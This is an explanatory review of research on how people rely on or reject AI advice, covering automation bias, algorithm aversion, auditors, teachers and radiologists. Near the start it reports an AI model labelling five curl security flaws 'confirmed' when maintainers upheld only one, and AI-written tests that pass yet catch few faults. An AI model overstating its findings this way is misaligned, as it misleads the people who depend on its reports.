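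Programmers can easily check AI-written code by running it, but the result can mislead them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that AI-generated tests are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people, even when they run and pass. It also describes a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" security flaws in curl, a program for transferring data, and curl's maintainers upheld only one. Because this case involved few claims and reviewers who knew the code unusually well, it is weak evidence of how many errors ordinary code reviewers catch.

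Some experts save effort by having another AI do the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One said an AI's criticism of a paper's code seemed correct but admitted they had not read all of the code. Another checked a criticism with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Using a second AI can make checking much less work, but its agreement adds little evidence if both tools tend to make the same mistakes.

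### Easy checks that people do not make

The effort of checking does not fully explain deference, because people sometimes let an error stand even when they could find it in seconds. The Greek teachers could have worked out the right mark by counting correct answers on a list, but on average they left about half or more of the error uncorrected.

The explanation may still hold for the teachers. Their student was invented, so checking may have brought no benefit to justify even a little effort. But the Manhattan lawyers had a real client and their reputations at stake, and could have looked up the cases in minutes. Perhaps they saw no need to check because they did not expect a chatbot to invent a case. In the earlier calculation, someone who believes that the AI is never wrong puts the value of checking at zero, so even an effortless check seems pointless.

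Easy checks also fail when people look at the information without taking it in, as many of the medical students did. Making the right page easy to open helps only if the reviewer reads it and is willing to act on it.

Complexity therefore predicts some behaviour, but not whether overreliance or algorithm aversion will follow. People tend to use more advice when a task is difficult, which helps if the advice is good. Uncertainty can increase or decrease reliance, depending on what people believe the tool can do. People are less likely to check thoroughly when checking takes a lot of time or effort, but making it easier does not ensure that they check.

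## Subjective and objective judgements

People also tend to trust algorithms less when a judgement seems personal or intuitive. Researchers call a task subjective if people think it depends on taste, intuition or individual circumstances (finding someone a partner, for example), and objective if people think it depends on measurable facts (finding the quickest route across a city, for example).

Both labels describe what people think about a task, and a task that seems subjective can still have a correct answer. For example, anyone can check a prediction about which jokes a stranger will enjoy by asking the stranger. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on auditors, cites a study in which an algorithm recommended jokes better than people did, yet people were reluctant to rely on it. A task can also seem objective when nobody can confirm the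 answer, as with valuing the drilling patent, which looked like arithmetic.

This matters because reviewers' willingness to follow the AI may depend on how the task feels, but whether they were right to follow it depends on the correct answer.

### Dating advice and stock prices

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments on consumers. In one, Facebook advertisements offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithmic one. For financial advice, the rates were almost equal, at 1.8% and 1.6%.

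People might have avoided the dating algorithm because they thought it would work badly, and they could have been right. A second experiment addresses this problem by keeping the task the same. Participants forecast a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second, although the description did not affect the index's future value.

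The difference nearly disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Their reliance was 0.36 with one description of the task and 0.40 with the other.

Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people were also more likely to click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it said that quantifiable data were the best way to choose a partner. Castelo and colleagues recommend describing tasks as measurable to increase the use of good algorithms. But the description does not make an algorithm's advice any better, so a vendor that calls its essay-grading software "measurement" might also make teachers more willing to accept its mistakes.

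People do not always prefer an algorithm for tasks they see as objective. Castelo and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in humans and algorithms for a range of tasks. Participants trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which repeated the study with language models.

The two field experiments included more than 56,000 people and the four laboratory studies over 1,400, but the participants were consumers considering a service for themselves. Clicks on a dating advertisement are weak evidence of how a trained reviewer would treat a recommendation on someone else's file.

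### When people prefer AI

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) covered far more tasks in a later review, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment.

Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). On other tasks, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63), written as *d* = −0.50. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI on these tasks is at about the 31st percentile of responses to humans.

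The review's supplement gives results for each combination of conditions, with eight outliers removed. The last column shows the range that should contain the true effect in a comparable new study about 80% of the time.

| Is AI seen as more capable? | Is personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average preference for AI (*d*) | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
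| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Failing to meet one condition was enough to produce aversion, and failing to meet both did not increase it. But three of the four ranges include zero, so we cannot reliably predict the result of a single study from the two conditions.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personal treatment the task needed. Some of the experiments date from the early 2000s, when participants may have had a much lower opinion of computers than the coders did.

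The review also complicates the idea that people distrust algorithms on emotional tasks and trust them on logical ones. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much logical reasoning and emotion each of 93 decision contexts involved, and these ratings did not predict when people would prefer AI. Among tasks at which AI seemed capable, for example, the average preference for AI was 0.18 for the more emotional ones and 0.07 for the less emotional ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. This does not refute Castelo and colleagues, because a task such as interpreting a contract can need plenty of reasoning without being measurable.

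Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. People may therefore use AI less than their stated attitudes suggest, although the Greek teachers did the opposite with harsh marks.

Very little of this evidence concerns professionals. Most of the 83 articles in the review are about people such as customers, patients, job applicants and news readers. Exceptions include the experiments by Logg and colleagues and a study of whether teachers use advice from computer models, but the review does not include the experiments on auditors. Its newest articles date from 2022, so it also offers little evidence about attitudes since chatbots became common.

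Another review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 consumers and finds a smaller average aversion of −0.21. It argues that consumers' resistance to AI is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

### Auditors and a bank's loan losses

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors discounted their firm's AI most when the client had based its own estimate on relatively objective inputs. If auditors reacted as consumers do, they should instead be most comfortable with AI when the evidence is objective, such as market data.

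According to the working paper, an earlier version of the study, the participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. They reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover in full. A bank that sets aside too little overstates its profits.

The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The two disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. Old appraisals needed updating because prices had risen, but the bank had raised the values more than the audit firm thought justified. Management was confident in its method and preferred not to change the figure. The auditors then proposed an adjustment.

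One of the two things the researchers varied was the stated source of the firm's evidence. Half the auditors read that it came from the firm's own valuation specialists, and half read that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The evidence was identical for both groups, and no real AI produced it. Both groups also read that the firm considered the source reasonably accurate.

The versions also differed in how the bank updated the property values. In one, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgement, research and brokers' opinions. In the other, the bank applied monthly figures from published price indices to every property in the same way.

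| How the bank updated property values | Average adjustment, human specialists | Average adjustment, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |
| Market data | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |

Auditors showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense when the bank used market data. They proposed 71% of the possible $28 million correction after input from human specialists, but only 40% after input from the AI. When the bank relied on its staff's judgement, the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant.

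Nobody knows the correct allowance for an invented bank, so the experiment cannot show that $11.20 million was too low. But the two averages in the bottom row cannot both be the right response to the same evidence. There was also good reason to doubt the bank's method, even though it looked objective, because the audit firm had examined three price indices and the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. Published data are easy to verify, but a client can still choose the data that suit it.

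The evidence for the overall discount is stronger than the evidence that it depends on the client's method. The interaction had a p-value of 0.02 in a one-tailed test, or about 0.05 in a conventional two-tailed test. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who answered questions about the case incorrectly. With everyone included, the one-tailed p-value rose to 0.16.

Those exclusions removed about a quarter of the auditors who saw AI evidence against market data, but only 6% of those who saw human evidence against staff judgement. The auditors left in the four groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced.

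Doubts about the AI's official standing do not explain the discount well. Auditors in both groups agreed that their firm considered the source credible, with average ratings of 5.92 out of 7 for the specialists and 5.61 for the AI. However, the auditors were more concerned about the AI's expertise than the specialists', and thought management would be harder to persuade with the AI's evidence. Adjusting for either belief did not remove the interaction. But the auditors, like the Greek teachers, gave their ratings only after making their decision.

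Only 4% of the auditors had used AI on an audit, and the case was set at the end of 2017. Gies College of Business (2025) describes audit and accounting firms as using AI every day, so auditors may now be more familiar with such a system. Later experiments still found discounts, but only under some conditions, such as when the memo was brief in Commerford and Holman's study.

### Whose evidence is objective

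The consumer and auditor results seem to conflict partly because "objective" refers to different things. Castelo and colleagues varied how objective the algorithm's task seemed, while Commerford and colleagues kept the AI's task and method the same and varied how objective the client's inputs seemed. Market data in the client's inputs therefore strengthened the case against the AI's advice.

The participants also differed in their personal stake in the judgement. A patient or job applicant is the person being judged, and may want someone to notice what is unusual about their case. Jackson Lu, who wrote the review with Qin, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want to see themselves as unique and feel that AI cannot grasp their personal situations. An auditor assessing a bank's loans has no such stake. MIT Sloan similarly notes that a recruiter may see CV screening as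 impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal.

Professionals might still want the people they judge to get individual attention, as a judge might for a defendant or a teacher for a pupil. The auditor experiments cannot test this. The results from the Greek teachers are weak evidence against it, since humanities teachers, whose subjects often seem more subjective, deferred more to harsh AI marks than science teachers did. But all the teachers were marking with an answer key, which is an objective task in any subject.

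Perceived capability is therefore the more likely of Qin and colleagues' two conditions to matter for auditors. Worries about the AI's expertise could explain a general discount, but not why the discount was so much larger when the client used market data, because the AI was the same in both versions.

The difference may arise because the auditors had to weigh the AI's advice against the bank's figure, which came with reasons and a management that wanted to keep it. Someone who sees a dating advertisement has no competing answer to consider. Commerford and colleagues propose that people give less weight to one side's evidence as the other side's becomes more persuasive, and that this effect is larger when the discounted evidence comes from an AI.

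Arithmetic shows why the last part of that proposal is needed. Suppose auditors divide the $28 million in proportion to how convincing each side seems. An adjustment of $22.13 million then means the human specialists seemed 3.8 times as convincing as a bank relying on staff judgement. The AI seemed 2.5 times as convincing as that bank, or about a third less convincing than the specialists.

The specialists seemed 2.4 times as convincing as the bank when the bank had market data. If the AI had again seemed a third less convincing than the specialists, auditors would have proposed about $17.2 million with the AI, but they proposed $11.2 million. A fixed discount therefore accounts for only $2.6 million of the $8.6 million gap between the specialists and the AI. Auditors may discount AI more heavily when the client has a respectable-looking alternative, or chance and the uneven exclusions may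 have produced much of the rest.

### A prediction and a test

Both sets of results fit the prediction that people will discount AI most when a rival answer seems better supported than the AI's. Objective facts should increase reliance on AI when they support its answer and reduce it when they support the rival answer. For a consumer seeking dating advice, the rival answer comes from a person who seems to understand relationships, while for the auditors it came from a bank with published price data. The prediction also fits Commerford and Holman's result, because a detailed memo gives the AI's figure more visible support.

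An experiment could test this by giving auditors the same recommendation from either human specialists or an AI, and varying the inputs behind both the recommendation and the client's figure. The two explanations predict different discounts for the AI version:

| Inputs behind the recommendation | Client's inputs | Discount if rival evidence matters | Discount if only the task's subjectivity matters |
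|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | Staff judgement | Smallest | Medium |
| Market data | Market data | Medium | Smallest |
| Staff judgement | Staff judgement | Medium | Largest |
| Staff judgement | Market data | Largest | Medium |

Commerford and colleagues' experiment resembles the first two rows, and its averages favour the rival-evidence explanation. The last two rows would show whether that explanation also holds when the AI's own inputs are subjective. For an AI, "staff judgement" could mean working from loan officers' written opinions instead of price indices.

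Using old loans whose eventual losses are known would also show which auditors were wrong to discount the advice. The researchers would need to analyse everyone they assigned to a group, including people who misremembered the case.

A separate experiment could test the role of personal treatment. Human resources staff would all see the same CV-screening tool, but would be randomly assigned to imagine being either the recruiter or an applicant. If people want personal treatment mainly for themselves, those in the applicant role should object to the tool more. If both groups object equally, professionals may also want personal treatment for the people they judge.

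## What reviewers do after seeing the AI make a mistake

Most of the auditors and consumers in these experiments judged an AI by its description. People who use one at work also see its results, including its mistakes. Noticing a mistake can make them reluctant to use a tool that is better than they are. After a long run of good advice, they may stop checking and miss the next mistake.

### Betting on a model that has made mistakes

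*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real past student, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast how well the student had done compared with classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. The model used the same facts.

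In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 10 or 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. Another saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whose forecasts would determine a cash bonus.

Betting on the model was always the better choice. People's forecasts about the students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and their forecasts about the states had 90% to 97% more. In the largest study, 1,036 online workers forecast the airline rankings. The table shows how many people bet on the model. The counts come from *Reproducing the original findings*, which repeated the analysis with the original data.

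| What participants saw before betting | Participants | Bet on the model | Average confidence in the model (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% | 3.75 |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% | 3.61 |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% | 3.34 |
| Both | 255 | 42% | 3.36 |

Of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts, 57% bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to bet on themselves.

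The same drop appeared in all four studies that compared the groups, including one in which participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people bet on it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study (p = 0.11).

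### Why a model's mistakes count for more

One explanation is that people expect too much of a model. In the large airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked 6 exactly right. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes a "perfect automation schema", an expectation of flawless performance that leads people to treat any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate.

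Losing confidence in the model was therefore partly a sensible correction, but betting on a worse forecaster was a mistake. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to get about 16 states exactly right and themselves about 9, yet 58% of them bet on themselves.

High expectations don't fully explain this either. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

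Beliefs about learning may also affect how reviewers respond to errors. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a model to keep repeating an error that a colleague would learn from.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who make the same mistakes, but some of this may be leniency towards oneself. Seeing the forecasts did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in their own forecasting in the three studies that tested it, but it did reduce their confidence in a stranger's in a fourth study. In that study, average confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.79 among those who had seen the stranger's. The equivalent figures for the model were 3.30 and 2.86, a slightly larger drop even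 though the model's errors were smaller.

### Whether professionals react the same way

None of the five studies tested professional reviewers. The laboratory participants averaged 21 to 24 years old, and the rest were online workers whose average age was in the thirties. The researchers ran the large airline study to replicate the smaller one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Repeating the effect with more online workers makes it less likely to be a chance result, but does not show that it occurs in people with years of training.

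An experienced admissions officer knows how hard it is to predict a student's success, so may be less surprised when a model gets it wrong. Professionals can also usually accept some recommendations and reject others, whereas participants in the admissions studies had to choose one forecaster for all ten paid forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

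The hospital radiologists who used an AI tool to detect lung clots rejected fewer of its positive findings in the second year than at first. They had presumably seen some false alarms by then, so one would not expect this drop if each visible mistake caused lasting aversion. But the hospitals did not randomly vary which radiologists saw mistakes. A good test would give practising auditors or radiologists the same tool, randomly vary whether they see its past errors, and measure whether they follow its advice on new cases.

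### Mistakes on easy cases

People seem to lose more trust in an automated aid when it makes mistakes on cases they find easy, as laboratory experiments on spotting targets have found. Someone who sees a target at once knows that the aid has failed, and may wonder how it could help with harder ones.

That inference can be wrong, because what is hard for people often differs from what is hard for software. A program that misreads a smudged date on an invoice might still be much better than an auditor at finding one duplicated payment among 50,000.

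Experts find more cases easy, so they probably notice more of an AI's errors and consider more of them inexcusable. They may also overestimate themselves when a task seems easy. In one of the admissions studies, the researchers paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer, rather than within 5. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts and bet on the model less often, although they were about as confident in the model as the other participants. It is still unclear whether professional reviewers also punish errors on easy cases more severely.

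### Early and late mistakes

Sanchez (2006) wrote in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that researchers had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether trust in an AI depends on when people see its mistakes. Some of their 116 participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, with labels from a simulated image classifier. The classifier was right on 19 and wrong on 21. Half the participants saw all the wrong labels first, and half saw all the right ones first. They rated their trust after every five photographs.

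People with entomology training trusted the classifier less on average when they saw its wrong labels first. The order made no such difference to novices, who trusted the classifier more than the trained people who saw the wrong labels first. The researchers conclude that novices over-relied on the classifier because they could not recognise its errors.

The lower average is weak evidence of a lasting bad impression, though. An unbiased person who reported the share of labels that had been right so far would give eight ratings averaging about 80% if the right labels came first and about 17% if the wrong ones did, even though 47.5% of the labels are right by the end in both cases.

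The size of the change in trust is a better sign. The unbiased person's rating would fall by 52.5 points when right labels came first and rise by 47.5 when wrong ones did. But the trained participants changed their ratings significantly more when right labels came first. They seem to have lowered their trust more readily when a good classifier turned bad than they raised it when a bad one turned good.

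The participants rated their trust in the classifier but did not have to make decisions with its help. The classifier was wrong more than half the time, so low trust was reasonable, and the experiment provides little evidence about a tool that is right in 95% of cases. It also provides little evidence about entomologists with decades of practice, because the trained group included students.

### False alarms and misses

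Since misses take more work to find than false alarms, reviewers probably notice fewer of them. False alarms may therefore damage an AI's reputation more than equally frequent misses do.

False alarms and misses may also affect behaviour differently. After many false alarms, people tend to ignore alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. After misses, people have reason to search more carefully when the AI flags nothing. Researchers still disagree about how separate these reactions are.

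In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed results from 99 professional airport security screeners. After a practice round with feedback, the screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-ray images of bags. A simulated explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas. It found 75% of the bombs in every condition, and also drew 32 wrong frames.

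Three groups of screeners saw the detector make different kinds of mistakes. In the first group, all the wrong frames were on bags with nothing prohibited inside. In the second, they were all on bags with a gun or knife somewhere else in the image, an error called a miscue. The third group saw both kinds. Trust in the detector was similarly low in all three groups, at about 3 on a 7-point scale, and the screeners were about equally likely to follow its correct alarms.

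But the groups that saw miscues missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points across conditions. The screeners recognised many of the wrong frames, so they may have examined the frame, dismissed it, and stopped searching too soon. If so, a reviewer can correctly reject an AI's output and still make a mistake because of it.

This is some of the best evidence on professionals, but it compares two kinds of false alarm, so it cannot show whether misses do more or less damage than false alarms. There was also no comparison group with an error-free detector. Huegli and colleagues add that experienced and inexperienced screeners still need to be compared.

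### When the AI keeps being right

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe how success can make people careless. Each correct recommendation increases a person's trust, and they put less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort feels justified, and they check even less next time. Researchers call the result "learned carelessness". Noticing an error reduces trust, and Reichenbach and colleagues expected this effect to be much stronger than that of a correct recommendation.

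In one experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on the relevant readings. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It was then right either 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

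*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier (20%) accepted its final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%). The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But these students kept checking the aid even as their trust recovered. They looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among those who had not seen a failure.

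The length of the successful run mattered less than the theory predicts. Among the students with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. These groups are too small to show that a longer run helps, but the results don't suggest that it hurts. The students' checking also did not decline significantly during the session. The experiment is therefore better evidence that seeing a failure protects people than that each further success makes them more careless. A mammography experiment that opened with ten correct AI readings tested a related question with radiologists.

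Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of them could not recall the readings correctly, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Like the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that never appeared, they recalled what the computer's answer would have led them to expect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats such lapses as a matter of attention. A software log of the pages a reviewer opened would show all five as having checked.

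### Practising with a tool that fails

If seeing a failure makes people more careful, an organisation could show trainees some failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people and an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. All the participants learned that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give false diagnoses during training.

Participants who had seen the aid give false diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Only about five participants (21%) accepted a false diagnosis in the test, too few to measure reliably how much the training reduced such errors.

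A companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault, on 23 engineering students. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

| Error in the later test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also met missed faults |
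|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted a false diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Students who had seen the aid miss faults checked the system more often when the aid raised no alarm, and they caught the first missed fault far more often than students who had only been warned. The warned students caught up after the aid missed one fault in the test. But neither group became better at questioning the aid's diagnoses, and on average students looked at only 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis.

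The students thus seem to have learned which part of the aid to distrust. If the same is true of radiologists, showing them tumours that the AI missed would not make them much better at rejecting false marks, so they would need to practise with both kinds of error. Each group had only about ten students, who were tested on the same day they were trained. Neither experiment shows whether the lesson would last for months in a job where real failures are rare.

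### Mistakes that nobody reports back

An instructor can reveal the right answer during training, but a reviewer at work may never learn it, and whether they do can depend on what they decided. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies this problem with a mathematical model, using the example of a doctor deciding, with a machine's advice, whether to perform a biopsy.

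| Machine's advice | Doctor's decision | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether the machine was right |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Whether the machine was right |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |

A doctor who rejects good advice (second row) or accepts bad advice (fourth row) gets no sign of the mistake. In reality, the patient may return with symptoms, but perhaps years later and to a different doctor.

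De Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who updates their opinion of a machine sensibly, but only after cases in which they acted. They prove that this person can remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. The person can also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school, points out that someone who keeps overriding an algorithm may therefore have no aversion to it. The paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often selective feedback has these effects.

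Even when doctors get feedback, it may not show whether they or the machine is the better judge. If both favour a biopsy, the result shows only whether they were both right. Cases on which they disagree are the only ones that can show which is better. If the doctor always follows their own opinion, the only informative cases are those in which the doctor wanted a biopsy and the machine did not, because a biopsy that only the machine favoured is not done.

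The decision that lets reviewers find out whether the AI was right differs between professions. The bail judges could find out by releasing the defendant, and the health inspectors by visiting the restaurant. An auditor who accepts the software's low-risk rating may never discover that the payment was fraudulent. Audit firms could find some of these errors by fully testing a random sample of payments, including some that neither the auditor nor the software considered suspicious. Hospitals can't perform biopsies at random, so they would have to follow patients over time.

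### Two reviewers with the same tool

An invented example shows how much the timing of an error can matter. Anna and Ben are equally skilled and use the same tool, which is right in 95% of cases. Both start out trusting it as if they had already seen it get 9 out of 10 cases right. They check every output, catching every error, until the tool's record, including those ten imaginary cases, reaches 95%. After that, they accept its outputs without checking and count each one as right unless someone tells them otherwise.

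The tool makes a mistake on Anna's second case. She catches it, and her estimate of the tool's accuracy drops to 10 out of 12, or 83%. It then takes 28 correct outputs to bring the estimate up to 95%, so she checks her first 30 cases.

In Ben's work, the tool makes its first error on case 60. He stopped checking after case 10, when only ten correct outputs had raised his estimate of its accuracy to 95%, so he accepts the wrong answer. If nobody tells him, he counts it as another success and puts the tool's accuracy at 69 out of 70, or 99%.

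Anna has reacted reasonably so far. But suppose she counted each error she saw as five errors. She would need 104 correct outputs after the first error before she stopped checking, and further errors would delay her more. In the long run, a tool that is right 95% of the time would look about 79% accurate to her. If she is right on 85% of cases herself, she would wrongly conclude that she is more accurate than the tool.

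Neither an early error nor a long run without one is very rare. If a tool is 95% accurate and cases come in random order, about one reviewer in ten would encounter an error in the first two cases, and about one in twenty would encounter none in the first 59.

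## Whether experience in the profession protects against automation bias

Anna and Ben were equally skilled, and only the timing of an error separated them. Real reviewers also differ in how long they have done the job, and it seems natural to expect the most experienced to catch an AI's mistakes. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. Experienced reviewers form their own judgement of a case instead of starting from the AI's.
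2. Their judgement is right more often than a beginner's.
3. They notice when the AI's answer conflicts with it.
4. They then keep their own answer.

All four conditions must hold in the same case for an experienced reviewer to resist an AI error. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer would resist only about 66% of the AI's errors.

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton's 1998 theory of technology dominance predicts that people with little experience of a task are more likely to over-rely on automation, according to the summary in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians more often revised a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with it. These revisions are not necessarily overreliance, because less experienced physicians' first diagnoses are more often wrong and so more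 often need revising.

Some evidence from other professions does not fit the prediction. In the flight simulators, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors, and the effect of the AI label on Greek teachers did not vary significantly with their years of teaching. Most experiments that directly compare experience levels come from medicine.

### Radiologists who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a suggested rating that they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes and months of practice in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI,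 Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for an average of two to three, and very experienced radiologists for an average of five to six. Experience therefore seems to have helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

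The very experienced group had only five members, so one or two unusual readers could have changed its average considerably. Some of the errors may have had nothing to do with the AI's suggestions, because nobody read the mammograms without AI. And because everyone started with ten correct suggestions, the experiment cannot show whether these made the radiologists trust the AI more.

A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. On half the scans, the tool had marked at least one healthy artery as an aneurysm.

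Three radiologists took part at each level of experience. Without AI, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19 of the 30 falsely marked spots as certainly clear. With the AI's marks on screen, they gave only 7 that rating, and they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 instead of 9. The moderately experienced radiologists rated 18 spots as certainly clear without AI and 14 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The very experienced radiologists gave 19 that rating both times.

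Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similarly steep gradient among 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, without images, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 language model. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk". Ten trainees were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

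Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the risk estimate was right, but in only 45% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees scored 91% when the estimate was right and 89% when it was wrong. On cancers, a wrong estimate cut the early-stage trainees' accuracy from 92% to 48%.

Part of the gap may be due to lack of skill. Even when given a correct estimate, the early-stage trainees put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted every answer that matched wrong advice as automation bias, so their count includes mistakes the trainees would have made without it. "Experience" in this study also means two or three extra years of training, so the results are weak evidence about specialists with decades of practice.

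### Forming a judgement before looking at the AI's

Most experiments dictate whether reviewers see the case or the AI's output first, which makes it difficult to test whether experienced reviewers form their own judgement before consulting the AI. Kim and colleagues, for example, told their radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. The very experienced radiologists still handled the false alarms well, so an independent first look may not be essential when the AI points to one spot that a specialist can check quickly.

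When the AI misses an aneurysm, the radiologist has no mark to check. Many of the radiologists assumed that a commercial tool was designed to find nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. Even the very experienced ones spent 23% less time on each scan when they used AI. The experiment included no scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, so it cannot show whether they would have found one.

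In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to both breasts in 15 mammography examinations. The radiologists chose when to click a button that revealed a simulated AI's suggestions. They clicked it in 84% of examinations, usually more than halfway through, so most of them had time to form an impression before seeing the suggestions.

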